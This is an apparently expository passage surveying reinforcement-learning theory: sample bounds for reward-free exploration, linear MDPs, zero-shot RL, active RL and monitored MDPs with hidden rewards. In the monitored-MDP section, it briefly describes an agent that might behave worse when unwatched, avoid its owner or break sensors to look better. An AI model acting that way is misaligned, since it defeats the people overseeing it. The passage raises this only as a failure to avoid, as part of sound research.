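Solving 1,000 separate learning problems is wasteful, because the agent learns something about the others from each one. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues merge these problems into one. Their agent uses its records to calculate how wrong its value estimates could be for any policy under any reward function. It then follows the policy that leads to the greatest uncertainty, and stops when the possible error from the starting state is at most $\varepsilon/2$. They found that Fiechter had proposed nearly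 the same algorithm in 1994 for a single reward function.

*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) improves the dependence on the horizon. The refined version of UCBVI saves a factor of $H$ by estimating how much the value of the next state varies, which an agent can't do without rewards. An exploration bonus that shrinks like $1/n$ after $n$ visits, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$, gives the same saving.

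Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, use an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, but let the agent set the changing rewards itself. The reward for a combination of state, action and step that the agent has visited $n$ times is $1/(c+n)$, where $c$ is a constant, so rarely visited combinations are worth more.

These artificial rewards approximate an ideal exploration policy. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the exploring agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $\mu^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for another policy $\pi$. The ideal exploration policy makes the sum of $\log\mu_h(s,a)$ as large as possible. Since moving slightly towards $\pi$ can't increase this sum any further,

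$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)-\mu_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le SAH.$$

Therefore, no policy can spend much time in places the exploring agent has rarely visited. An agent that doesn't know the transitions can't compute the ideal policy directly, but Ridel and Cohen prove that their algorithm has nearly the same property, except in places that hardly any policy reaches.

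### Why being ready for every reward costs a factor of S

To evaluate an action, the agent needs the average value of the next state. If $\hat p$ is its estimate of the transition probabilities $p$, the error is

$$\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s')-p(s')\big)V(s').$$

Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. It has seen each state about 100 times, give or take 10. If the states' values $V$ were fixed beforehand, with 50 states worth 1 and the rest worth 0, most of these deviations cancel out when the agent estimates the action's average value, and the typical error is 0.005. The estimated probabilities only have to give an accurate average of $V$.

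If someone chooses $V$ after seeing the records, they can give a value of 1 to exactly the states the agent has seen too often. The individual errors then don't cancel, and the total error is about 0.04. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 63 times as many visits. In general, the worst error over all value functions is on the order of $\sqrt S$ times the error for a fixed one. Since errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, removing this factor takes on the order of $S$ times as much data.

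The ideal exploration policy shows how these errors add up over an episode. After $N$ episodes, the agent has about $N\mu_h(s,a)$ samples for each state, action and step. For a fixed value function, its error there is about $\sigma_h(s,a)/\sqrt{N\mu_h(s,a)}$, where $\sigma_h(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total error for a policy $\pi$ is at most about

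$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi_h\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{N\mu_h}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\mu^\pi_h\,\sigma_h^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi_h}{N\mu_h}}\;\le\; H\sqrt{\frac{SAH}{N}}.$$

The last step holds because the variances along an episode sum to at most $H^2$. Setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N=H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. If the agent must be ready for every value function, each error can be $\sqrt S$ times as large, and $N$ becomes $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

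A fixed list of $m$ reward functions falls between these cases, but much closer to the first. The agent has to rule out an unlucky error for each reward function on the list, which multiplies the number of episodes by about $\log m$. This factor is only logarithmic if the list has polynomial length. Covering all reward functions is like covering a list whose length is exponential in $S$, so the factor is of order $S$.

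The factor of $S$ therefore comes from requiring exploration to prepare for every possible reward function. If the reward function is fixed independently of the data, hiding it during exploration adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed in the worst case. Li, Yan and colleagues prove that for small enough $\varepsilon$, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for a list of unseen reward functions, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound by Domingues and colleagues for a single reward function that the agent knows from the start.

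In easier MDPs, knowing the reward in advance can still help a lot. A robot that knows all its deliveries will be on the ground floor doesn't need to map the upper floors.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the factor

To prove that the extra episodes are unavoidable, Jin and colleagues start with a single state from which every action leads to one of about $S$ final states. The final states are almost equally likely, but each action makes some of them slightly more likely than others. The reward depends only on the final state. If a designer rewards a particular half of the final states, the best action is the one most likely to reach that half. Because the designer could choose any half, the agent has to learn which final states each action makes more likely, and this takes on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

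They then place about $S$ copies of this problem at the ends of a branching path that the agent already knows. A reward of 1 at one of the copies forces any good policy to go there first. Since the agent doesn't know which copy the designer will choose, it has to learn all of them, which takes $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Finally, they make the agent stay in the last state it reaches and collect the reward there at every remaining step. Each mistake then loses about $H$ times as much reward, which multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2$.

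Each action in this construction has about $S$ unknown probabilities, compared with one in the construction by Domingues and colleagues.

Ridel and Cohen add the last factor of $H$ to the lower bound. In their construction, the agent can wait before setting out, and the probabilities in each copy change from step to step. The reward function can require the agent to leave at a particular time, so the agent must learn about $H$ different versions of every copy. Their lower bound of order $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ confirms a conjecture by Li, Yan and colleagues and shows that the algorithm by Ménard and colleagues is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

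### The bounds in numbers

The table lists the leading terms for both settings. The last column gives their values for $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, without constants or logarithms. The total reward of an episode is at most 10, so the permitted error is 5% of the maximum.

| The agent must be ready for | Source | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of rewards | Zhang, Ma and Singla | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 million |
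| A fixed list of rewards | Li, Yan and colleagues; Ridel and Cohen | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.6 million |
| Every reward | Jin and colleagues | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 16 billion |
| Every reward | Kaufmann and colleagues | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.6 billion |
| Every reward | Ménard and colleagues | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 million |

At the best rates, exploring enough to be ready for every reward function takes 160 million episodes, compared with 1.6 million for a single one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the extra factor of $S$ as worthwhile when there are many tasks. Here, exploring once for every reward function takes fewer episodes than exploring separately for each if there are more than 100 of them. If the reward functions are on a fixed list, the agent can handle them all together in about as many episodes as it needs for one.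 Full reward-free exploration is mainly useful when later reward functions depend on the data, as when a designer watches the robot and then changes its reward.

The figure of 1.6 million is optimistic because it omits a second term in the bounds for a fixed list. For Li, Yan and colleagues' algorithm, this term is $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$, or about 51 quadrillion episodes in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, or 800 million. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the best guarantee in the table for a fixed list is therefore the reward-free bound of 160 million episodes, which covers every reward. Their bound becomes smaller than the reward-free one only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/H=0.1$, and its leading term dominates only below about $1/(SH)=0.001$. The reward-free lower bound applies only to errors up to 0.2 in this example, so it doesn't prove that 160 million episodes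 are necessary at 0.5.

The power of $H$ depends on conventions that differ between papers. In the table, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may change from step to step. If they stay the same, the agent can combine data from different steps. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, study this case and also scale the rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. Their bound is $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ and depends only logarithmically on $H$. In the example, an error of 0.5 out of 10 becomes 0.05 out of 1 on their scale, which gives 16 million episodes. On the table's scale, their bound would be $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Their result also covers tasks like Go, where a single step can give the whole reward.

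If many robots can explore at once, the number of rounds may matter more than the number of episodes. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives an algorithm that lets a polynomial number of agents learn the transitions in $H$ rounds, changing their policies only between rounds. Algorithms that adjust the policy after every episode are harder to split among agents.

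### When only reward samples arrive

Zhang, Ma and Singla show that it matters whether the agent receives the reward as a formula or as samples in the planning phase. Their algorithm, UCBZero, explores by running optimistic Q-learning with every reward set to zero. Only the exploration bonuses remain, so the agent seeks out states and actions it has rarely tried. It then receives reward samples for $N$ tasks and runs Q-learning on its recorded data once for each task. UCBZero needs on the order of $H^5SA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and no algorithm can avoid the factor of $\log N$.

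If the number of tasks is unlimited, no finite number of episodes is enough. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 20 times. In about one task in a million, all 20 samples are 1. Across several million tasks, the agent will probably greatly overrate the action in at least one. An agent with the formulas would know that the mean is 0.5 in every task.

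This limits the argument that learning the rewards takes few samples. With 100 states and 4 actions, a single task has 400 mean rewards, compared with 40,000 transition probabilities. With 1,000 tasks, there are 400,000 mean rewards, ten times as many as transition probabilities. The number of visits needed still grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks, because each visit provides a reward sample for every task.

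### Linear MDPs

An agent in a large environment can't visit every state, so it has to generalise. It can do this in a linear MDP because the mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that reward-free exploration in a linear MDP takes at most on the order of $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states.

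Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$. They also proved that an agent that knows the reward function from the start needs at least on the order of $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Both bounds contain $d^2$, so preparing for every reward no longer multiplies the number of episodes by a factor that grows with $d$.

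The upper bound relies on the structure of the transitions. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the feature vector and $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\nu(s')$ for the transition probabilities, where $\nu$ is unknown. For any value function $V$,

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\phi(s,a)^\top w,\qquad w=\sum_{s'}\nu(s')\,V(s').$$

Whatever reward function is revealed, the agent only has to estimate the $d$ numbers in $w$ for each step, which it can do by linear regression on its records. It needs data in every direction of the feature space beforehand, so the algorithm rewards it for exploring directions where it has little data. The algorithm requires less precision in directions that are harder to reach, for the same reason that Jin and colleagues can neglect rare states.

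The lower bound shows that knowing the reward doesn't reduce the exploration needed in the worst case. Each action in the construction is a point $\phi$ on a $d$-dimensional sphere and leads to a rewarding state with probability $1/2+\theta^\top\phi$. The agent knows the reward but not the vector $\theta$, and the best action may lie in any direction, so the agent has to explore all $d$ directions even for this one reward function.

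In linear MDPs, the gap in $d$ disappears because the problem with a known reward becomes harder. The gap remains for tabular MDPs, which are linear MDPs with $d=SA$. With 100 states and 4 actions, the tabular bounds contain $S^2A=40{,}000$ for every reward and $SA=400$ for a known one, whereas $d^2$ is 160,000. The comparison by Wagenmaker and colleagues concerns the hardest linear MDPs, which are harder than any tabular MDP with the same number of features.

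A gap in the dependence on the horizon $H$ may also remain. When $H=10$, $H^5$ is 1,000 times as large as $H^2$. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect that better proofs could close this gap.

If the reward is linear in the features, the planner only needs the reward's values at the recorded steps. Otherwise, it must be able to evaluate the reward at every state and action, which requires a known reward in the strict sense.

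### When only the optimal values are linear

A weaker assumption is that the optimal value of each action is linear in the features, while the transitions need not be. Wang and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration can then take on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even if every transition is deterministic.

Their construction resembles a maze in which every fork has two branches. One of the $2^{H-2}$ final branches leads to a special room, and all the others lead to an ordinary room. The special room has two doors, one of which leads to a treasure. With $H=40$, there are about 275 billion final branches. Without rewards, the agent can only find the special room by trying the branches one at a time. After 11 billion episodes, it has at most a 4% chance of having visited the special room.

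When the agent then receives the reward function, it can use it to work out which branch leads to the special room and that the treasure is valuable, but not which door leads to the treasure. If it has never been in the room, it has to guess. An agent that had the reward function from the start could have gone straight to the room and tried both doors in two episodes. More generally, Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy that a polynomial number of samples is enough for deterministic systems of this kind if the agent receives rewards while it explores.

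The features don't help during exploration because they describe the optimal values, which depend on a reward function the agent doesn't have yet. In a linear MDP, the features also describe the transitions, so the agent could try a few well-chosen branches and use them to predict where the others lead.

With a simulator that lets it start from any state, the agent no longer needs exponentially many samples. In the maze, it can start in the special room and try both doors. In general, it selects $d$ state-action pairs at each step whose features can be linearly combined to produce those of all other pairs, and queries the simulator for the state each selected pair leads to. This takes only $dH$ queries. Once the reward function is revealed, the agent works backwards from the last step, computing the exact values of the selected pairs and using linearity to get all other values from them.

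### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Researchers also train neural networks without rewards and give them a task afterwards. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, an agent first learns about an environment without rewards, then must produce a good policy as soon as it receives a reward function, without further training.

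Most methods summarise the reward function in a short vector $z$. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way of doing this. The agent learns features $\varphi(s)$ of each state and approximates the reward as $r(s)\approx\varphi(s)^\top z$. It also learns successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of the features of the states it will visit under policy $\pi$. The value of an action is then

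$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)\approx\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z.$$

Suppose a robot has one feature for being in the storage room and another for being at the charger. One policy has successor features $(6,1)$ and another has $(2,4)$. If only the storage room gives reward, $z=(1,0)$ and the policies are worth 6 and 2. If the charger becomes three times as valuable as the storage room, $z=(1,3)$ and the policies are worth 9 and 14. The robot can switch to the second policy without any new experience.

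To find $z$ for a new task, the agent needs a small set of states with their rewards. It then computes

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi\, r],$$

which is ordinary linear regression of the rewards on the features. A policy network that takes both the state and $z$ as inputs chooses the actions. The agent therefore doesn't need the reward function's formula, as long as the labelled states are varied enough.

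*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* points out that such a summary is necessarily an approximation. A reward function on 100 states consists of 100 numbers, so a vector of 10 numbers can't represent every such function. If the robot's features don't distinguish wet floors from dry ones, the regression gives both the same reward, and the robot won't avoid the wet ones even if the labels penalise them. The tabular guarantees don't have this limitation, but in exchange they include the factor of $S$.

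Recent methods differ mainly in how they learn the features and what they do with them. Among the families reviewed in *ABI* (2026), forward-backward methods split the probabilities of reaching future states into two learned factors, while TD-JEPA (2025) learns by predicting its own internal representations of later states. Most of these methods train a policy network together with the features. *ABI* instead learns one representation from a dataset without rewards and uses it to score short action sequences proposed by existing policies. The policies need no retraining, so the same representation can guide several of them.

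*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) compares its method with forward-backward learning, TD-JEPA and others on ExORL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks. ExORL supplies a fixed dataset that contains no task-specific rewards but covers the states and actions widely. The agents start with the kind of data that reward-free exploration algorithms spend most of their episodes collecting. Good results on ExORL show that a method can use such data for new tasks, but they don't show that the agent could have gathered the data itself. If the dataset has no records from a room, the robot can't learn from it how to reach a shelf in that room, whatever $z$ is chosen.

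## Rewards the agent earns but cannot always see

A household robot's actions count from the start, unlike those of an agent in reward-free exploration, which count only once it receives the reward function. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as any other, but nobody tells the robot so. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to describe how an agent should treat hidden rewards. The agent should not conclude that everything is allowed when nobody is watching, or that it can improve its work by avoiding the owner or breaking the sensors.

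Hidden rewards differ from sparse ones. A sparse reward is nearly always zero, but the agent sees each zero and can learn from it. When a reward is hidden, the agent sees only a blank, usually written $\bot$, and the actual reward could be anything.

Treating unseen rewards as zeros can mislead an agent. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) simulated a robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and can take a penalty of 0.2 to check its reward for the current step. A robot that recorded every unseen reward as zero never stopped checking, because watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0.8 if it checked and nothing if it didn't. A second robot, which discarded all steps with unseen rewards, kept checking whenever it watered a plant. A third estimated the unseen rewards from those it had seen, and it soon stopped checking.

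### Paying to see a reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward, which incurs a penalty $c$. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) defines the agent's goal as maximizing the total reward, including rewards it didn't observe, minus all penalties. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 for each additional patient. If the treatments still look almost equally good after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money.

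The value of a query is hard to calculate because one observation rarely changes which option looks best. Suppose lever A has given a reward of 1 on 12 of 20 pulls and lever B on 8 of 20. If the next pull of B gives 1, B's average rises only from 0.40 to 0.43, still well below A's 0.60. An agent that looks one query ahead therefore stops querying, even though a dozen more observations could raise B's average above A's. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of results the agent might see, and two levers and 10,000 pulls give on the order of $10^{16}$ combinations.

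Krueger and colleagues suggest a shortcut for levers. The agent estimates $\hat m$, the number of queries in a row that it would take to change its mind about the best lever. It also estimates how much reward it would lose by committing to its current favourite for good. It pays for a query only if

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\times(\text{expected loss from committing now}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the user tunes. With a fee of 2, $\hat m=10$ and $\alpha=1$, changing its mind would cost the agent 20. If committing now would lose 0.01 per pull on average, querying is worthwhile with 5,000 pulls left, because the expected loss is 50. With 1,000 pulls left, the expected loss is only 10, so the agent should commit. Information loses value as the remaining time shrinks, so the best strategy for levers is to query for a while and then stop permanently.

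In problems with many states, the agent also has to decide where to query. Querying the reward of the opening position in chess is pointless, since every game begins there. The agent sees transitions without the penalty that a query carries, so it may do best to learn where its actions lead before it queries any rewards.

Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing a reward by comparing how well the agent would do with and without that knowledge. Their agent queries more often when this value is high, many episodes remain or the query fee is low. In simulations of 4,096 episodes, this rule did well on a long path that forks only near the end, because it didn't query rewards that every route collects. On a simple chain with one reward at the end, it earned more reward than competing methods but lost that advantage to fees by querying too often. When the fee was high, an agent that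 never queried did very well on the chain.

Schulze and Evans use a planner that simulates possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. In these simulations, a query only lowers the total reward unless the simulated agent uses what it learned. They tested a standard planner, BAMCP, on two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, with 0.5 deducted for each query. With 30 pulls, it almost never queried. Their modified version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn from simulated rewards. With more than 15 pulls, its total reward was usually close to that of always choosing the better lever and making three queries.

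On 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ scored 60.2 on average, while a simple rule that queries the reward on the first $N$ visits to each state-action pair scored 55.7. But the simple rule scored higher on all the structured tasks that lasted 50 episodes, by 42.9 to 32.9 on the hardest one. Schulze and Evans attribute this to BAMCP++'s fixed number of simulations, which covered a smaller share of the possible futures as the tasks got longer.

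### Why an optimistic agent never presses the button

Optimism works when each visit either confirms a high estimate or corrects it, but a visit may do neither when rewards are hidden. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) illustrate this problem in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can press a button to see what the coins are worth, but pressing it carries a penalty. If it doesn't press the button, it still earns the reward for any coin it collects but doesn't see that reward. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button.

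Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large coin 1. The small coin is one step away, the large coin is ten steps away, and collecting either ends the episode. Pressing the button takes one step and costs 0.2, which the agent knows. With a discount factor of 0.99, an optimistic agent that starts by valuing each coin at 1 compares these plans:

| Plan | Optimistic value | True value | What the agent learns about the coins |
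|---|---|---|---|
| Take the small coin | 1.00 | 0.10 | Nothing |
| Take the large coin | 0.91 | 0.91 | Nothing |
| Press the button, take the small coin | 0.79 | −0.10 | The small coin is worth 0.1 |
| Press the button, take the large coin | 0.70 | 0.70 | The large coin is worth 1 |

The agent takes the small coin, sees a blank instead of the reward, and so has no reason to change its estimates. It makes the same choice in every later episode. If the rewards were visible, it would learn in the first episode that the small coin is worth only 0.1, and would walk to the large coin in the second.

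Reducing the penalty for pressing the button would not help, because any positive penalty gives a plan that includes the button a lower optimistic value than the same plan without it. Schulze and Evans explain that an optimistic agent acts as if its favourable model of the world were correct, and an agent that already has the correct model never needs to accept a penalty for information. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and acts as if it were true, fails for the same reason. Ordinary Q-learning also fails, because it learns that any action is worth less with a query than without one.

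A learned reward model could estimate the rewards the agent can't see, but the model improves only when the agent sees rewards. More frequent rewards don't solve the problem either. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling consider a corridor in which every ordinary step has a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The agent gets useful information at every step, but it still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner.

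An agent that knows the reward function walks to the large coin in the first episode. Assuming known rewards removes the whole difficulty of this corridor, even though it has only two coins and simple transitions.

### Exploring without optimism

Parisi and colleagues solve the problem by separating exploration from the estimated rewards. At each step $t$, their agent does the following:

1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, and makes this its goal. The state includes whether the button is on.
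2. It divides $\log t$ by the number of times it has tried the goal.
3. If the result is above a threshold, it heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

"Taking the small coin with the button on" is one of these combinations, so the agent eventually tries it, even if it looks unprofitable. To learn how to reach each combination, the agent trains a separate value function with an artificial reward for getting there, as in Jin and colleagues' algorithm for reward-free exploration. The agent can always see these rewards because it computes them itself.

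The agent explores less over time because $\log t$ grows slowly. With a threshold of $\bar\beta$, it sets out for any given combination at most about $\log t/\bar\beta+1$ times in the first $t$ steps. If each trip takes at most $\bar D$ steps on average, the expected fraction of time it spends exploring is less than

$$\frac{SA\bar D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar\beta}+1\right),$$

which goes to zero. With 80 combinations, trips of 10 steps and the threshold of 0.01 that they used in their experiments, this bound is still above 100% after a million steps. After 100 million steps, it is about 1.5%.

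The agent's behaviour converges to the optimal policy if it can get from any combination to any other and can see each reward under some circumstances. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly this happens.

They tested the rule in eight small environments, each in one version with all rewards visible and five that hid rewards in different ways. One of the five hid a random half of the positive and negative rewards. In the other four, the agent could see rewards only by taking a penalty for each look, pressing a button, taking a penalty to consult whichever of four experts was available at that step, or carrying out a sequence of penalized actions in the right order. Purely optimistic Q-learning was best when rewards were visible and transitions were deterministic, but it failed even when rewards were hidden only at random. The new rule usually found the optimal policy in every version, although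 its advantage was not statistically significant in River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent back.

These tests measured the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring, so they left out the fees and poor moves during training. The agent was still exploring when training ended. A user who has to pay for every query during training might prefer a method that explores more selectively.

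### Monitored MDPs

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe all these ways of hiding rewards with one model, the monitored MDP. It combines an ordinary MDP, the environment, with a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. Write $r^e$ for the environment's reward and $s^m$ and $a^m$ for the monitor's state and action. The agent sees

$$\hat r^e_t\sim M(r^e_t,s^m_t,a^m_t),$$

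where $M$ may return a blank. Its goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of $r^e_t+r^m_t$, where $r^m_t$ is the monitor's own reward, such as a fee.

In the corridor, the monitor's state is whether the button is on. In active reinforcement learning, the monitor has a single state and two actions, asking and not asking. A household robot's monitor may include the owner's location and the range of each sensor. The robot can learn how this monitor behaves and then try a risky way of stacking dishes when the owner is home to rate it.

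One could instead treat the reward for a spill as arriving only when the owner comes home and finds the wet floor. However, the robot's state would then have to include a record of everything it did while alone. Otherwise, the reward would depend on more than the current state and action.

A monitor is truthful if it always shows either the correct reward or a blank. Assuming that the monitor is truthful rules out mistaken ratings and monitors that show zero whatever the robot does.

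If the agent can see every environment reward under some circumstances, the problem is solvable, because enough exploration reveals the optimal policy. Otherwise, several reward functions may fit everything the agent could ever see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem unsolvable if no single policy is optimal for all of these reward functions, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one. For example, a problem in which the agent never sees any reward is hopeless.

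*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is unsolvable if there is even one reward the agent can never see. The two definitions differ when the hidden reward doesn't affect the best policy. For example, if every route starts with the same step, the agent doesn't need to know that step's reward.

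For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent seek a minimax policy, which is the best policy if every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. In their example, one path leads to gold bars, a second to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure that the agent would never see. Under the minimax policy, the agent takes the gold. If the third path leads to the treasure, the agent does worse than it could have, but it could not have learned this by exploring.

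### Optimism, pessimism and a search for visible rewards

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, builds on an optimistic algorithm for ordinary MDPs called MBIE-EB. They extend it in three steps.

The first step gives each unknown quantity its own exploration bonus. The optimistic reward for a combination of environment and monitor states and actions is

$$\bar R^e+\frac{\beta^e}{\sqrt{N^e}}+\bar R^m+\frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{N^m}}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}.$$

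Here $\bar R^e$ and $\bar R^m$ are the average rewards seen so far, and the $\beta$s set the sizes of the bonuses. $N^e$ counts only the visits to the environment's state and action in which the agent saw the reward. $N^m$ counts all visits to the monitor's state and action, and $N$ counts visits to the combination of both states and both actions. Because the counts are separate, a robot that learns the reward for washing a plate while its owner is at home doesn't have to relearn it for when the owner is out.

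This step is enough for a guarantee in solvable problems. But if the agent can never see a reward, $N^e$ stays at zero, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps going back.

The second step therefore treats any environment reward the agent has never seen pessimistically, assigning it the lowest possible value until the agent first observes it. After that, the optimistic formula applies. This stops the endless visits, but it can also discourage the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see.

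The third step adds separate episodes in which the agent ignores the ordinary rewards and only tries to see new ones. In these episodes, it receives an artificial reward for trying combinations whose environment reward it has never seen. After $n$ failed attempts with a combination, this artificial reward is an upper estimate of the probability that the next attempt succeeds:

$$1-e^{-b/n},$$

where $b$ sets the confidence level. With $b=5$, the estimate is 39% after 10 failures, 5% after 100 and 0.5% after 1,000. The agent also receives a small bonus for combinations it has rarely tried. In the experiments, the number of search episodes grew only like the logarithm of the total, so the search took up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

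Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, ignoring logarithms. $S$ and $A$ count combined states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. The theorem also calls for on the order of $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5)$ search episodes, so the total probably grows with $S^2$ instead of $S$.

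Hidden rewards add the factor $1/\rho$ to the bound for ordinary MBIE-EB. If the monitor shows a reward only 5% of the time, the agent needs about 20 attempts to see it once. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that this factor is essentially unavoidable for any algorithm in the bandit setting.

Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than the earlier rule by Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling on 43 of the same 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well on the other five. In a further test, some cells of a grid had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these cells, while the earlier rule kept entering them because nothing corrected its random initial guesses.

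This test favours pessimism because the hidden rewards really were as bad as possible. Part of the advantage comes from the initial guesses, since the earlier rule would also eventually learn to avoid the cells if it started with pessimistic guesses. Kazemipour and colleagues also tuned their algorithm's bonuses by hand for each environment.

When the monitor in the grid showed rewards only 5% of the time, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps to find the minimax-optimal policy. An agent with hidden rewards may therefore not know where its actions lead, what rewards they earn, or when it can see those rewards.

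### Guessing the rewards in an unwatched room

A tabular agent cannot use the rewards it sees in one room to learn about rewards it cannot see in another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's watering robot has too many states for a table, more than $10^{18}$, so it predicts rewards with a neural network. In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. This problem is formally unsolvable because nothing the robot sees rules out that watering is harmful in the right half. The robot still learned to water the plants properly in both halves.

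The robot succeeded because the plants on the right needed the same care. When the researchers added cacti to the right half, with a hidden penalty of 1 per watering, the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it had never seen a penalty for watering one.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained 500 reward models on data from the watched half, where the robot could now see the penalty for watering cacti. They put several unfamiliar kinds of plant in the other half. A cautious robot drew ten of the models at random and improved its policy according to the one that scored the policy lowest. A robot using a single reward model watered one of the unfamiliar plants about four times per episode. The cautious robot watered that plant about a fifth as often and ordinary plants slightly more often.

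This kind of caution depends on the models disagreeing about unfamiliar plants. If all 500 models made the same wrong prediction, the robot would be confident in it. The robot may also neglect an unfamiliar plant that needs water.

Hidden rewards cause similar problems in recorded data. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) studies fixed datasets in which only some steps have an observed reward. The transition estimates can use all steps, but the uncertainty about the rewards depends only on the steps whose reward was observed.

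More data doesn't help with a reward component that the agent never sees. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) splits the reward into an observed part and an independent hidden part, and derives a regret bound for Thompson sampling. The average regret from the observed part shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ attempts, while the hidden part leaves a constant loss per attempt. For example, if a set of tests misses a bug, a program with that bug can pass all of them, however often the agent runs them.

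### A known reward function that doesn't help

In a monitored MDP, the agent always sees the environment's state, so if it knew the reward function, it could work out every hidden mean reward. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers agents whose goals concern things they may not perceive. For example, someone who donates to a malaria charity usually doesn't see the donation's effect on the people the charity helps.

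Kosoy gives an example with three states and two actions in which the agent knows the reward function but can't learn to act well. Imagine two buttons, one red and one green, and a lamp in another building. One button turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The reward is 1 when the lamp is on, 0 when it is off, and 1/2 before the agent has pressed anything. The agent never sees the lamp or anything else that depends on it.

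No mistake is permanent, since the agent could always press the other button next time. But it has no way of finding out which button is better. If both possibilities are equally likely, it expects 1/2 per step whatever it does, for a discounted total of

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Someone who knew which button turns on the lamp would get 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step:

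$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

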